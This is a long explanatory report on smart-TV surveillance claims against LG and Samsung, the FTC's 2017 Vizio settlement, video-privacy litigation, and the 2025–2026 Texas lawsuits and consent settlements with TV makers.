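Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, published a video called "216,000,000 Spy TVs" in early September 2026. It worked with another channel, Level1Techs, and three independent security researchers. ChannelNews' *LG Smart TVs Are Hard Core Spying Devices Both On & Off* reports that the team spent more than 500 hours and about $70,000. They recorded network traffic, decrypted the firmware and took full control of some test sets to read their internal logs. Anselmi and colleagues did not have this access to the software.

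LG has confirmed part of what they found. One television identified 38 other devices on the local network, including employees' phones that had never connected to it, a 3D printer and an air purifier. LG said in a statement, printed in full in TechRadar's *'It's extremely creepy'*, that the claims in the video "are not true". But it also said that its sets can scan for nearby devices, which it called a standard function. The Next Web also noted that LG had denied the claims while confirming that its sets can scan.

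The remaining disagreement is about why televisions scan for other devices. A television needs to find a phone before the phone can send it a video, so a scan is not suspicious in itself. However, LG's advertising arm tells clients that it can reach 363 million "addressable secondary devices" through 49 million American televisions, or more than seven for each set. It could identify these devices from shared IP addresses without any scanning, and we can't tell from the figure which method it uses.

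Gamers Nexus also found that ACR could stay active when the set was only displaying an HDMI input. Three other groups of testers have observed the same thing, so this finding is well supported. Gamers Nexus estimated that one set exchanged about 4 gigabytes of ACR-related traffic a month, or roughly 7 kilobytes a second if the television is on for five hours a day. That is far too little for full screenshots at the rates LG has quoted, but about enough for compressed sound. We therefore cannot determine from the volume whether the set was sending fingerprints or something closer to a recording.

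The most alarming claims concern the microphone. The team reported capturing sound while the screen appeared to be off, and in one test an offline set stored the sound and uploaded it when the connection returned. But ChannelNews cautions that some of the more dramatic demonstrations used a television the researchers had already broken into. Malwarebytes' *LG TV flaws could let attackers listen in, even in standby mode* (2026) presents both the standby recording and the offline storage as things a compromised set could do. This is serious because the team also reported flaws that could let an attacker take control of a set, but it is a different claim from saying that LG itself records the room.

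LG says its televisions process voice only when someone holds down the button on the remote, or says a wake word such as "Hi LG" after turning on far-field voice recognition. It says the set checks for the wake word locally and deletes the sound immediately. A set waiting for a wake word must keep its microphone on, so an active microphone in standby is consistent with both accounts. To decide between them, someone would need to show what an unmodified television with ordinary settings stores and sends.

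Gamers Nexus accused LG of lying and challenged it to publish evidence. Information Age's *‘They’re lying’* (2026) reports Gamers Nexus's complaint that LG had said nothing about the security flaws. This complaint is fair, because LG can hardly promise what its televisions will never do while an attacker might be able to control them. But the challenge also asks LG to prove a negative. According to tbreak, Tom's Hardware, which published LG's denial, did not independently reproduce every part of the investigation.

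LG also worded its statement on ACR carefully, saying that if a user does not consent, "ACR data is not used for advertising purposes". That leaves open whether the TV still collects the data. Côté found that turning ACR off generally stopped the traffic he could identify.

### Samsung and the borrowed microphone, 2026

In October 2026 a researcher using the name "log4j" posted a series of claims about a 2025 Samsung television. After noticing advertisements that seemed suspiciously well targeted, the researcher had gained full access to the set's operating system and begun reading its software. Borja (2026), in *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, reports that OpenAI banned the researcher for "cyber abuse", which suggests that the researcher used one of its models for the work.

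log4j described a package called "always on voice" that counted sounds such as barking dogs and crying babies and reported the counts to Samsung. On televisions without microphones, log4j said, the software looked for one in a connected soundbar or Bluetooth device. Bradbury (2026), in *Samsung TVs without mics may listen through soundbars, researcher says*, notes that nobody had independently verified these claims.

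Samsung advertises part of this. Its Pet Care and Family Care features listen for barking and crying so they can alert the owner, and they can work in standby. Samsung is now withdrawing Family Care, partly because it kept mistaking babies on the screen for babies in the room. Because Samsung advertises these features, TechRadar's *A hacker claims Samsung's smart TV software is doing secret reporting* found the story less sinister than it first sounded. But Sharma's *No mic?* points out that Samsung advertises the detection, not the reporting of counts to its servers, so the advertised features do not fully answer the charge.

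The evidence for that reporting is thin. Sood (2026) explains in *Researcher raises alarming privacy concerns about Samsung TVs, even those without mics* that the screenshots show what the software appears able to do, but not that a set sent any counts to Samsung. log4j has not publicly demonstrated a recording through a soundbar either. Software often contains functions that are switched off or that serve only some TV models, so finding them quickly with an AI model does not show that they run. Recording a set's network traffic, as Huntley did, would be a much better test, although encryption now makes this harder.

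The researcher log4j also said that Samsung's software tracks which YouTube videos people watch, how far they get and which advertisements they skip. This claim has received less attention but is more relevant to ACR. Laboratory tests have found little ACR traffic during YouTube viewing, so if log4j is right, the set may be recording app viewing by some other route that those tests would have missed.

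### Who knew before the owners did?

The table lists the main cases in which outsiders described data collection by a television or its recognition software. "In use by" gives the earliest date the evidence supports, and the practice may be older.

| Collection | Type | In use by | Reported | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG's channel and file-name logs | Platform log without ACR | May 2013 | November 2013 | LG admitted it |
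| Samsung's voice commands | Voice capture | February 2015 | February 2015 | Testers replayed commands; no evidence of ambient recording |
| Vizio's viewing records | ACR | February 2014 | February and November 2015 | Vizio described them to investors |
| Samba TV's viewing records | ACR | 2013 | July 2018 | Samba described its business openly |
| LG's standby audio | Voice capture | Unknown | September 2026 | LG denies it; not reproduced on an unmodified set |
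| Samsung's use of soundbar microphones | Voice capture | Unknown | October 2026 | Not demonstrated |

Huntley discovered the tracking about six months after his set was manufactured, which Zeus News dates to May. Vizio's ACR ran for a year before Consumer Reports wrote about it and for 21 months before Angwin did. Samba's software had been on televisions for about five years when the *New York Times* explained it to a general audience. The trade press had covered ACR from the start, so these delays do not measure how well the companies kept a secret.

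Huntley was quick partly because he could read the traffic from his LG television and the setting had an unusually plain name. Makers have since encrypted more of what their televisions send, which protects viewers from eavesdroppers but also prevents owners from checking the data themselves. An outsider must now break into the set, as Gamers Nexus did, or happen to find a flaw like the one in Vidaa.

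None of the ACR cases began with a maker telling owners plainly, on the screen, that it would record what they watched and sell access to the results. The companies disclosed the practice to other audiences. In September 2022, LG announced in a press release that its own ACR technology would reach millions of televisions in 27 countries (LG, 2022). The release was public four years before many LG owners heard of ACR from a YouTube video.

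## What did the Vizio case settle, and what did it leave open?

The FTC and New Jersey sued Vizio on 6 February 2017 and filed an agreed order with the complaint. A federal judge in New Jersey signed the order eight days later. It required Vizio to ask owners before recording what they watched. The order did not apply to other television makers, and because Vizio settled, no judge decided whether recording without asking had been illegal.

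### The charges

The central facts in the complaint were that Vizio sold TVs with ACR switched on, that it also added ACR remotely to sets people already owned, and that the one-minute notice on those older sets did not link to the settings menu or the privacy policy.

The FTC made three charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The first deception charge was that Vizio presented its "Smart Interactivity" setting as a source of programme suggestions without adequately disclosing that it recorded what people watched. Vizio then passed each household's viewing records to other companies. The second deception charge was that Vizio did not provide the suggestions. The third charge was that tracking people without their consent was unfair, however Vizio described the setting.

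A company can usually answer a deception charge by describing its product honestly in future. An unfairness charge concerns the practice itself. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

People who owned Vizio TVs could hardly avoid tracking they did not know about. The benefits of the tracking are harder to dismiss, because income from viewing data may have made the TVs a little cheaper. But the relevant comparison is between tracking with and without consent, and Vizio's platform profits grew quickly in the years when it had to ask for consent.

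The weakest part of the case was its claim of injury. The complaint calls viewing data sensitive and asserts that sharing it without consent harms people, but it does not describe anyone who lost money or a job as a result.

The FTC's acting chairman also had doubts about treating household viewing as sensitive information. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Concurring Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, supported the charge that Vizio had concealed the data collection, because people who knew about it might have bought a different television or changed the settings. But she pointed out that the FTC had long defined sensitive information to include financial and health records, Social Security numbers, information about children and precise location. It had never before alleged in a complaint that a household's viewing was sensitive. She wrote that there might be good policy reasons for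 doing so, but that the FTC Act does not let the agency find a practice unfair mainly on public policy grounds.

This criticism of the complaint is fair, since the FTC barely argued the point. I am less sure that the charge would have failed in court. The Act lets the FTC treat established public policy as evidence, and Congress had already passed laws protecting records of cable viewing and video rentals. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, and second-by-second tracking on millions of televisions reasonably fits that description.

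Ohlhausen voted for the settlement anyway, and it passed 3–0. The campaign group Public Knowledge welcomed the settlement and said the FTC had "determined" that viewing history was sensitive, according to Next TV's *Vizio Settles Smart TV Data Collection Complaint*. That was too strong, since the FTC had only alleged it.

### Twenty cents a television

Vizio agreed to pay $1.5 million to the FTC and $1 million to New Jersey. New Jersey suspended $300,000 of its share and would cancel that amount after five years if Vizio complied. That left $2.2 million, or 20 cents for each of the 11 million televisions in the FTC's announcement. A later court estimate of 16 million affected sets would lower that to 14 cents each.

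Owners received none of this money. In a reply below the FTC's notice for businesses, a staff member told angry readers that individual refunds would have been too small to justify the cost of printing and mailing cheques, so the federal share went to the Treasury. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the provision used against Vizio, does not authorise monetary relief, so a court could no longer order even that payment under it.

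The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2017) was much tougher on Vizio's conduct. Before collecting any viewing data, Vizio must tell the owner, separately from any privacy policy or terms of use, what it will collect and share, with what kinds of company and for what purposes. The owner must then give express consent, and Vizio must ask again if the terms change materially. The on-screen notice must be unavoidable, so a message that disappears by itself is no longer enough.

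The order does not require Vizio to make refusing as easy as agreeing, or to keep every feature working for people who refuse. Samba TV's acceptance rate was more than 90% at the end of 2016, which suggests that a company can still have a lot of influence over the answer under an opt-in rule.

Vizio also had 120 days to destroy viewing data it had collected before 1 March 2016. It could keep data if the owner had given proper consent or if the law required it, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. The cut-off probably reflects the message Vizio sent to its sets that month, the first to mention viewing data. The date is an odd choice, because the FTC criticised that message in its complaint for timing out after 30 seconds and not giving easy access to the settings. The order did not require Vizio to delete data from the next 11 months. It also did not require Vizio to recall the records it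 had already licensed to others, as one reader of the FTC's notice complained.

Vizio neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Its general counsel, Jerry Huang, said the company had never paired viewing data with names or contact details and that the FTC had not claimed otherwise. His statement is consistent with the complaint. But Vizio's arrangement with its data aggregator shows that a company can learn a good deal about a household without putting a name in the viewing log.

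Huang also said that the case related only to viewing data used in the "aggregate" to create summary reports, which does not match the complaint. The FTC used that word for audience measurement and for judging advertising campaigns, but it also alleged that from March 2016 Vizio supplied data for targeting ads at particular people on their other devices.

### How long does the order last, and whom does it bind?

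Vizio's duty to obtain consent has no end date because the order is a permanent injunction, which the New Jersey court kept the power to modify and enforce. The supervision ends in February 2037, after 20 years. Until then, an independent assessor, whom the FTC must approve, reviews Vizio's privacy programme every two years. Vizio had to hand over the initial assessment, but it sends the later ones only when the regulators ask. The order does not require anyone to publish the assessments, so owners cannot easily learn what the assessors found.

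The order also covers Vizio's successors, so Walmart's purchase of the company did not end it. Its consent requirement applies to viewing data from a "Smart TV", which the order defines as one of Vizio's own televisions or monitors. It is unclear whether the requirement would protect someone whose television came from another brand but ran Vizio's software.

The consent order did not bind Samsung, LG or Roku, because they had not agreed to it. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2017), from a separate lawsuit by Vizio owners, explains that a judge's authority to enter a consent order comes from the parties' agreement, so such an order closely resembles a contract. The court added that the owners probably could not enforce Vizio's promises, which left enforcement to the FTC and New Jersey.

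Vizio argued that the consent order made the owners' request for an injunction unnecessary. The court disagreed, partly because Vizio had not submitted a sworn statement or other evidence that it had stopped collecting the data. In 2019 the same court gave 6 February 2017, the day of the settlement, as the date Vizio stopped collecting data without consent.

Huang said the FTC had now made clear that every smart-TV maker should ask for consent first, and the FTC's notice for businesses did give that advice. But a maker that ignored it could have fought the FTC in court, where the agency would have had to prove the substantial injury that Ohlhausen doubted.

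The case may still have influenced other makers. A year later, Consumer Reports found that all five brands it tested asked for permission during setup. We cannot tell how much of this was due to the FTC, since the makers had also seen two years of bad publicity and lawsuits.

### What did the owners get?

Owners did better by suing Vizio themselves. The federal courts combined 30 cases in California, and in October 2018 Vizio agreed to pay $17 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2019), the lawyers received $5.6 million of this. Owners submitted claims for 655,161 televisions and could expect about $16.50 for each. Those televisions were 4.1% of the 16 million that qualified, so most owners received nothing.

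Lack of notice does not fully explain the low number of claims, since the administrator estimated that notices of all kinds had reached 74% of those eligible. Vizio displayed a notice of the settlement on more than 5 million of its televisions, so it could evidently use the screen to tell owners about their privacy rights when it had to.

The court also noted that $17 million was more than Vizio had earned from licensing the data, which means licence fees were at most about $1 per set over the three years. The owners alleged that Vizio had warned in a securities filing that objections and opt-outs would jeopardise its growth strategy. Yet by late 2022, when Vizio was collecting the data with consent, licence fees were worth roughly $2 to $8 per set every year.

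Under the settlement, Vizio had to delete any viewing data it still held from February 2014 to February 2017 and have an outside party verify the deletion. This closed the 11-month gap the FTC had left, though more than two years later.

A similar lawsuit might be harder to bring now. Vizio told the court that it had put mandatory arbitration clauses in its warranty in late 2015 and in the terms of its SmartCast app when it launched the app in 2016. Such clauses often stop customers from suing as a group. The court postponed deciding which owners had to go to arbitration, and the parties settled before the question came up again.

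The lawsuit produced a useful ruling on fingerprints. The owners claimed that ACR violated the Wiretap Act, a federal law against intercepting the contents of communications. Vizio replied that its samples were "tiny" and "unrecognizable". In July 2017 the California court found nothing in the main precedent to suggest that a sample's size or recognisability mattered. It accepted that samples of a programme could plausibly count as its contents, and quoted a patent describing how the software samples whatever is on the screen. The court let the claim continue based on the owners' allegations, but did not find that Vizio had broken the law.

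### Does a 1988 video-rental law cover televisions?

The owners also relied on the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA). Congress passed it in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of videos rented by the family of Robert Bork, a nominee to the Supreme Court. The act makes a "video tape service provider" liable if it knowingly discloses personally identifiable information about a "consumer". *California Federal Court Dismisses Adtech Class Action* (Maatman, Donoho and colleagues, 2025) gives the damages as $2,500 per person. For 16 million owners that would be $40 billion in theory, so a company in Vizio's position has a strong incentive to dispute whether each of the act's terms applies.

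Vizio argued that it sold televisions, and that video providers were companies such as Netflix or Hulu. If a television maker counted as a provider, it said, the makers of Blu-ray players, wireless routers and even cars might count too. The judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2017) that a letter carrier who delivers a videotape is not in the video business, because the job is not tailored to delivering videos. But Vizio allegedly built streaming apps into its sets, made agreements with the companies behind them, and advertised its televisions as a "passport" to entertainment. These allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

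The owners then had to show that they were consumers, which the act defines as renters, purchasers or subscribers. They argued that they were subscribers, although they had no subscription with Vizio in the usual sense. The judge found this plausible because they said they had paid extra for the built-in apps and Vizio kept supplying them with software updates.

The hardest question was whether Vizio had disclosed information that identified anyone. Appeals courts had used two different tests:

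- **The broader test** asks whether the information is reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal what a person watched.
- **The narrower test** asks whether an ordinary person could readily use the information to identify the viewer.

The judge preferred the broader test but thought the owners might meet either one, because Vizio allegedly disclosed MAC addresses and details of other devices in the home.

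In November 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind California's federal courts, adopted the narrower, ordinary-person test in *Eichenberger v. ESPN*. It ruled that ESPN did not disclose personally identifiable information when it gave an analytics company the serial number of a viewer's Roku device and the names of the videos he had watched. This must have weakened the case against Vizio, which settled about ten months later. The test suits a list of rentals with a name at the top, but it is a poor test for ACR data because a data aggregator can match an IP address to a household, even though an ordinary person can do little with one.

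ACR fits the law badly in another way. The judge treated Vizio as a video provider because of its streaming apps, but ACR mostly records what comes from an antenna or through the HDMI socket. If someone plays a disc, Vizio supplies only the screen. The act also refers to "prerecorded" tapes and similar materials, so it may not cover a live football match.

The US Chamber of Commerce asked the Ninth Circuit to review the Vizio decision. In its brief, *In re Vizio Inc Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the Chamber argued that the act should not apply to data shared for targeted advertising, a business that did not exist in 1988. I don't find this decisive, because Congress covered "similar audio visual materials" as well as tapes and presumably expected the technology to change. But it helps explain why the act's definitions are such an awkward fit.

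An independent ACR company is in a stronger legal position than a television maker. Maatman and colleagues report that in October 2025 another federal judge in California dismissed a case against Samba TV. The judge reasoned that Samba had collected information about people's use of a video product but had not provided the product itself. The claims under California privacy law failed because the viewers lived in North Carolina and Oklahoma. Their claim for invasion of privacy failed because they had not identified any embarrassing or otherwise private information that Samba had collected.

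The decision came from one trial judge, and the viewers had permission to amend their complaint, though Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, call it "powerful precedent". Still, it shows that if two companies held identical records of what a household watched, the VPPA might, strangely, apply only to the one that also supplied the video.

The Supreme Court is now considering who counts as a consumer under the VPPA. In *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, Salazar had subscribed to an online newsletter and sued over the sharing of his viewing data. The Court must decide whether a consumer has to obtain audiovisual goods or services from the provider, or whether any of its goods or services will do (Baker Botts, *Supreme Court to Take On Definition of Consumer Under VPPA*). According to *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory* (Ford, 2026), the justices appeared likely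 to side with Salazar when they heard the case on 14 October 2026, though several suggested that they might limit such lawsuits. A win for Salazar would help television owners show that they are consumers, but they would still have to show that the maker is a video provider and that the data identifies them.

### What did other authorities do?

European regulators had started looking into smart TVs earlier. In 2013 the Dutch data protection authority found that TP Vision, the maker of Philips televisions, was recording people's online viewing and app use without properly informing them or obtaining valid consent. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office made inquiries about LG after Jason Huntley's discovery in November 2013, but did not fine the company.

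In 2016 a Frankfurt court ruled against Samsung's German subsidiary in a case brought by a consumer association. Samsung had presented its privacy policy as 56 screens of text on the television, which the court considered unsuitable for informing buyers. The court also required Samsung to warn buyers that a connected set could collect personal data.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, opened an inquiry into the whole smart-TV industry in December 2017. It reported in July 2020 that nearly all the makers active in Germany had privacy policies with serious transparency problems that violated European data protection law. One common fault was that a single policy covered many products and services, so buyers could not tell what applied to their television. Unlike the FTC, which had bound Vizio without ruling on other companies, the Bundeskartellamt had no power to enforce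 consumer law against the makers.

California passed a law on connected televisions in 2015, after the alarm about Samsung's microphones. Manufacturers must prominently tell people about voice recognition during setup. They may not sell recordings collected to improve the feature, or use them for advertising. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. It does not cover viewing data, which Vizio was already collecting from Californian homes by default.

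In July 2018, a week after the *New York Times* article on Samba TV, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC to investigate the privacy practices of smart-TV makers. By the end of 2024, the FTC had not announced a case over ACR against any maker except Vizio.

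## What have the lawsuits by US states changed since 2025?

On 15 December 2025, nearly nine years after the Vizio case, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued the television makers Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL. Samsung and LG have since settled without paying anything, by agreeing to ask Texans more clearly before they collect viewing data. Sony, Hisense and TCL were still fighting the suits in July 2026.

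### What Texas alleged

The nearly identical petitions rely on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which bans false, misleading or deceptive conduct towards consumers. Texas sought up to $10,000 per violation, and up to $250,000 where the person affected was 65 or older (Brodkin, 2025, *Texas sues biggest TV makers, alleging smart TVs spy on users*). If a court counted one violation per television, a maker with a million sets in Texan homes would face up to $10 billion, but so far that figure has served only as leverage.

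Texas also has a general privacy law, in force since July 2024, and lawyers at the firm Frankfurt Kurnit found it odd that Paxton had not used it. He may have wanted to move quickly. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the privacy law gives a company 30 days to fix a problem, whereas Paxton could sue for deception at once. His petitions also started that 30-day period.

Texas claims that the sets capture what is on screen as often as every 500 milliseconds, without informed consent. The Record's *Texas sues 5 smart TV manufacturers over data collection practices* reports that ACR can allegedly capture doorbell-camera feeds and photos sent from a phone. Paxton's office added that the technology put passwords and bank details at risk.

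The petitions' warning about passwords goes further than the evidence, since the sets appear to send fingerprints rather than pictures. By 2021 Vizio was making more profit from its platform as a whole than from televisions, but the petitions wrongly claim this of ACR data alone.

Texas has a stronger case on how the makers obtained consent. According to the Samsung petition, which Brodkin quotes, a new owner clicks through several pages to a screen with four notices, including one for ACR, under the name "Viewing Information Services", and one for personalised advertising. The only prominent button is "I Agree to all", so an owner can opt in with one click, but opting out allegedly takes "approximately 15+ clicks" across four or more menus.

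iClarified (2026) reports that the petition against LG alleges owners can opt in to automatic content recognition (ACR) with one click but need more than 40 to opt out. Hisense owners allegedly need more than 20 clicks just to find the page explaining that "Enhanced Viewing Service" means ACR.

These counts exaggerate the problem a little. In the petition, the route to Samsung's ACR switch has six steps. The figure of 15 is for opting out of "ACR and related ad tracking", which also requires changing a second setting elsewhere. A switch in a menu will always take more clicks to reach than a button the television displays unprompted.

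It would be fairer to compare accepting with refusing on the setup screen itself, and the makers look worse on that comparison. Lon.TV's *Texas Files Suit Against Smart TV Makers Over Spying Features* (2025), a reviewer's account of the petitions, notes that the TCL and Hisense screens shown in them often have no clear "disagree" option. In some cases, refusing also disables core features.

Texas also made the more radical argument that targeted advertising is not a legitimate reason to collect viewing data, because a television does not need the data to work. If a court accepted this, ACR advertising would be open to legal challenge even in homes where the owner had agreed to it. Samsung's settlement does not adopt the argument, and lets the company collect the data for advertising once it has consent.

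### The argument about China

Hisense and TCL are Chinese companies, and Texas treats this as a separate danger. In its petition against Hisense, Texas alleges that Chinese law requires the company to hand over Texans' data if the Chinese government asks, and that Hisense does not tell buyers this. Brodkin notes that the TCL petition does not include this allegation. In both petitions, Texas claims that the Chinese Communist Party could use viewing data to compromise judges and officials or to spy on critical infrastructure workers.

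This argument is about what could happen. The passages Brodkin quotes do not identify any viewing record that reached the Chinese government. The concern is reasonable, since a log of what a judge watches at home might well be embarrassing. But a foreign government could also try to buy such data from an American broker, or steal it, whatever the TV maker's nationality.

### How the judges responded

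Paxton asked for orders to stop the collection while the cases went ahead, and got one against Hisense within two days. The judge found good cause to believe that Hisense's practices were false, deceptive or misleading, and barred it from collecting, using or selling Texans' ACR data.

This order is probably no longer in force. Temporary restraining orders in Texas normally last 14 days, and a judge can extend them only once unless the other side agrees to more. Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, wrote after LG's settlement in May 2026 that the order was still in force, but cited no extension.

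On 19 December, judges in two other counties refused Paxton's requests to restrain LG and TCL, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton's Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025). Texas dropped the LG case four days later and refiled it in a different county on 29 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Again Faces Paxton Data Recording Case Following Texas Refile* (2025).

In Texas's case against Samsung, Judge Benjamin Smith granted a restraining order on 5 January 2026 but cancelled it the next day after discovering that the court had already scheduled a hearing on the question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Judge Granted Paxton TV Spying Victory by Mistake* (2026). Also on 6 January, the Texas Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Major Win by Stopping Samsung* (2026) described Samsung as one of five companies "found to have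 been" collecting personal data through ACR. Smith held the hearing on 9 January and denied Texas's request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Defeats Texas' Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026).

Three of the four TV makers known to have faced a request for a restraining order were able to keep their systems running, so Samsung and LG settled without a court having already shut theirs down. A judge can refuse a restraining order without thinking the defendant is innocent.

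### What Samsung agreed to

Samsung and Texas announced their agreement on 26 February 2026, and the judge signed it the next day. Collin County District Court's *Agreed Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) bars Samsung from collecting viewing data through ACR without a Texan's "affirmative express consent". Before asking, Samsung must explain what it will collect, why, and how the owner can change their mind later. The explanation must be unavoidable and easy for an ordinary person to understand.

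The requirements for the screen depend on the TV's model year. Samsung had 30 days to add a summary to the setup screens of its 2025 models. The summary had to include a sentence much like one in the judgment, which says that the service uses ACR "to identify and analyze content on your device". From the 2026 models onwards, the notice must have its own screen, separate from the terms of service and the general privacy notice, and Samsung had 180 days to make this change.

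The separate screen is an improvement on "I Agree to all", but the sample sentence is weaker because it does not mention advertising. Samsung must disclose its purposes somewhere in the request, but the judgment does not provide the wording, and viewers could easily mistake "identify and analyze content" for a description of a picture-quality feature.

It is unclear whether Samsung must ask owners of older televisions for consent again. The ban on collecting data without consent took effect in late August 2026 and applies to every internet-capable set that Samsung sold in Texas, whatever its age. Someone who pressed "I Agree to all" in 2022 probably did not give consent as the judgment defines it. On a strict reading, Samsung should have asked that person again or stopped collecting. However, the detailed instructions about screens start with the 2025 models and do not require Samsung to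 ask again on older sets.

Samsung admitted no wrongdoing. It maintained that its existing notices followed Texas rules and, in a statement reported by Android Authority, that its televisions "do not spy on consumers". In the judgment, Texas recognised Samsung's privacy practices, "including measures that exceed industry norms", although ten weeks earlier it had called the same televisions part of "a mass surveillance system".

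The table compares the judgment with the 2017 settlement between Vizio, the FTC and New Jersey.

| | Vizio, 2017 | Samsung, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $2.2 million | None |
| Consent before collection | Required, with no end date | Required until February 2031 |
| Data already collected | Vizio had to destroy most data from before March 2016 | No deletion |
| Outside checks | Independent assessment every two years until 2037 | None |
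| Who benefits | Owners of Vizio sets across the United States | Texas residents with sets that Samsung sold in Texas |

Samsung got off more lightly than Vizio on every point. This must be partly because Texas had a weaker case. Vizio had allegedly switched ACR on without asking, while Samsung had asked, if badly. But Texas also gave up any claim it could have brought against Samsung over the same conduct, including claims under the privacy law. With no assessor and no duty on Samsung to report, the state will have to check for itself whether Samsung is complying.

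### What LG agreed to

LG settled on similar terms on 11 May 2026. It must get consent when it explains the data collection or immediately afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026). The explanation will appear on LG's website and as a pop-up on the television. *Litigation Roundup* (Casady, 2026) reports that the injunction lasts five years and that LG admitted no liability. Secure Privacy says that LG, like Samsung, paid no fine.

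News reports disagree about whether the LG settlement requires an opt-in or an opt-out. National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) calls the "upfront opt-out" the main change, while Bloomberg Law says LG must get consent before collecting data. The difference matters because under an opt-out rule, anyone who ignores the pop-up is tracked. The two descriptions can both be right if LG has to ask first and provide an easy way to withdraw consent, as Samsung must under its judgment.

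The two settlements also deal with China, although both companies are South Korean. LG's bars it from transferring viewing data to the Chinese Communist Party. Samsung only declared that it had never sent Texans' viewing data from the United States to China and would not start. Neither promise is likely to burden the company much. They may be more useful to Texas as a model for the cases against Hisense and TCL, which are Chinese and would be more restricted by such a term.

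Those two cases and the one against Sony were continuing in the summer, according to InternetUA's *Смарт-телевізори стежать за тим, що ви дивитеся* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American reporting.

### Does anyone outside Texas benefit?

Nobody outside Texas has a legal right to the new screens. Even Texans cannot enforce Samsung's promises themselves, because the judgment gives rights only to the parties.

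Secure Privacy argues that the changes will spread beyond Texas because maintaining a separate version of the software for one state would be wasteful. That is plausible for the layout of a setup screen but less convincing for data collection. Makers can tell roughly where a television is from its IP address, and they already run ACR differently in different countries. Samsung could show everyone the new screen and still treat an old "I Agree to all" as sufficient consent in Ohio.

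### Children's data and the streaming services

Other states have sued over different parts of the business. Michigan sued Roku in federal court in April 2025, alleging that it collected children's personal information, including viewing data and voice recordings, and let other companies collect it, without the parental consent that federal law requires for children under 13. Florida sued under state law that October, accusing Roku of selling children's data while ignoring signs that the viewers were children. Roku disputes the allegations and told reporters after the Michigan filing that it does not use children's viewing information for targeted advertising.

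A better consent screen would not resolve these complaints. Even if the adult who sets up the family television knowingly agrees to ACR, it will also log what the children watch. Lon.TV notes that the Texas petitions raise a related concern about games consoles, since many players are under 13.

California has focused on people's right to opt out under its privacy law. The streaming service Sling TV agreed in October 2025 to pay $530,000 after the state accused it of making opting out confusing. Disney agreed in February 2026 to pay $2.75 million over allegations that opting out on one device or service did not carry over to the others on the same account. Both sums are small for a large company, but each is more than Texas got from Samsung.

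Texas has since extended its lawsuits to streaming. On the day it announced the LG settlement, it sued Netflix for allegedly misleading viewers about how the company collects and shares their data. Casady reports that the state is again asking for $10,000 per violation. A win would cover the viewing records kept by an app, which the ACR settlements do not cover.

### Private lawsuits

Owners have also sued, with mixed results. A federal judge in California threw out most of a proposed class action against Sony, including more than a dozen wiretapping and privacy claims, but let two common-law claims go ahead, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*. Five Samsung owners filed a class action in 2026, partly under the VPPA. Swift (2025) reported in *US privacy claims against Samsung, Sony, Samba over smart TVs mount* that litigation against Samba TV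 was continuing in December 2025, two months after a judge had dismissed a case against the company.

The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow took a different approach to claims against LG by signing up LG owners for individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides each person's claim separately. Thousands of such claims brought at once can be expensive for the company.

The first of the four notices on Samsung's setup screen was a "Dispute Resolution Agreement". If it requires arbitration, as such agreements generally do, the click that turned on ACR also made it harder for the owner to join a class action about ACR.

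### What happens when people get a plain question?

Whether the new consent screens change the business depends mostly on how many people refuse tracking. The best-known figure for televisions, Samba's 90% opt-in rate, came from a screen where the request for consent was unclear.

Research on websites suggests that the buttons matter at least as much as the wording. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi and colleagues tested cookie notices and found that removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, and people may treat a new television differently from a website. But a first page without a refuse button is close to what Texas alleges about "I Agree to all".

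Apple offers a larger but less clear-cut example. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The request has one button for yes and another for no. Analytics firms' estimates of the share of users who agree have ranged from less than a fifth to nearly half, partly because the firms count different groups of people. Even the highest estimate is far below Samba's 90%.

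Samsung's judgment does not clearly require a consent box like Apple's. Consent must be "freely given" and unambiguous, but the text does not require that refusing be as easy as agreeing, or that the TV keep all its features for people who refuse. Samsung could probably comply with a large "Agree" button and a small "Not now" underneath.

Suppose a fairer consent screen cut the share of households agreeing to tracking from 90% to 67%, about the size of the effect in the cookie experiment. The maker would keep about three-quarters of its viewing records. Audience measurement would hardly suffer, since ratings companies relied for decades on panels of a few tens of thousands of homes. Cross-device targeting would lose about a quarter of its reach, because companies would have no viewing records for the households that declined. Home-screen advertising would continue as before.

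If households agreed to tracking at Apple's rates, the damage would be much greater. A maker that could follow only a fifth of its households would still have a good measurement business, but advertisers who wanted to target particular families couldn't reach most of them. Vizio's growth under its consent order suggests that the damage need not be that severe.

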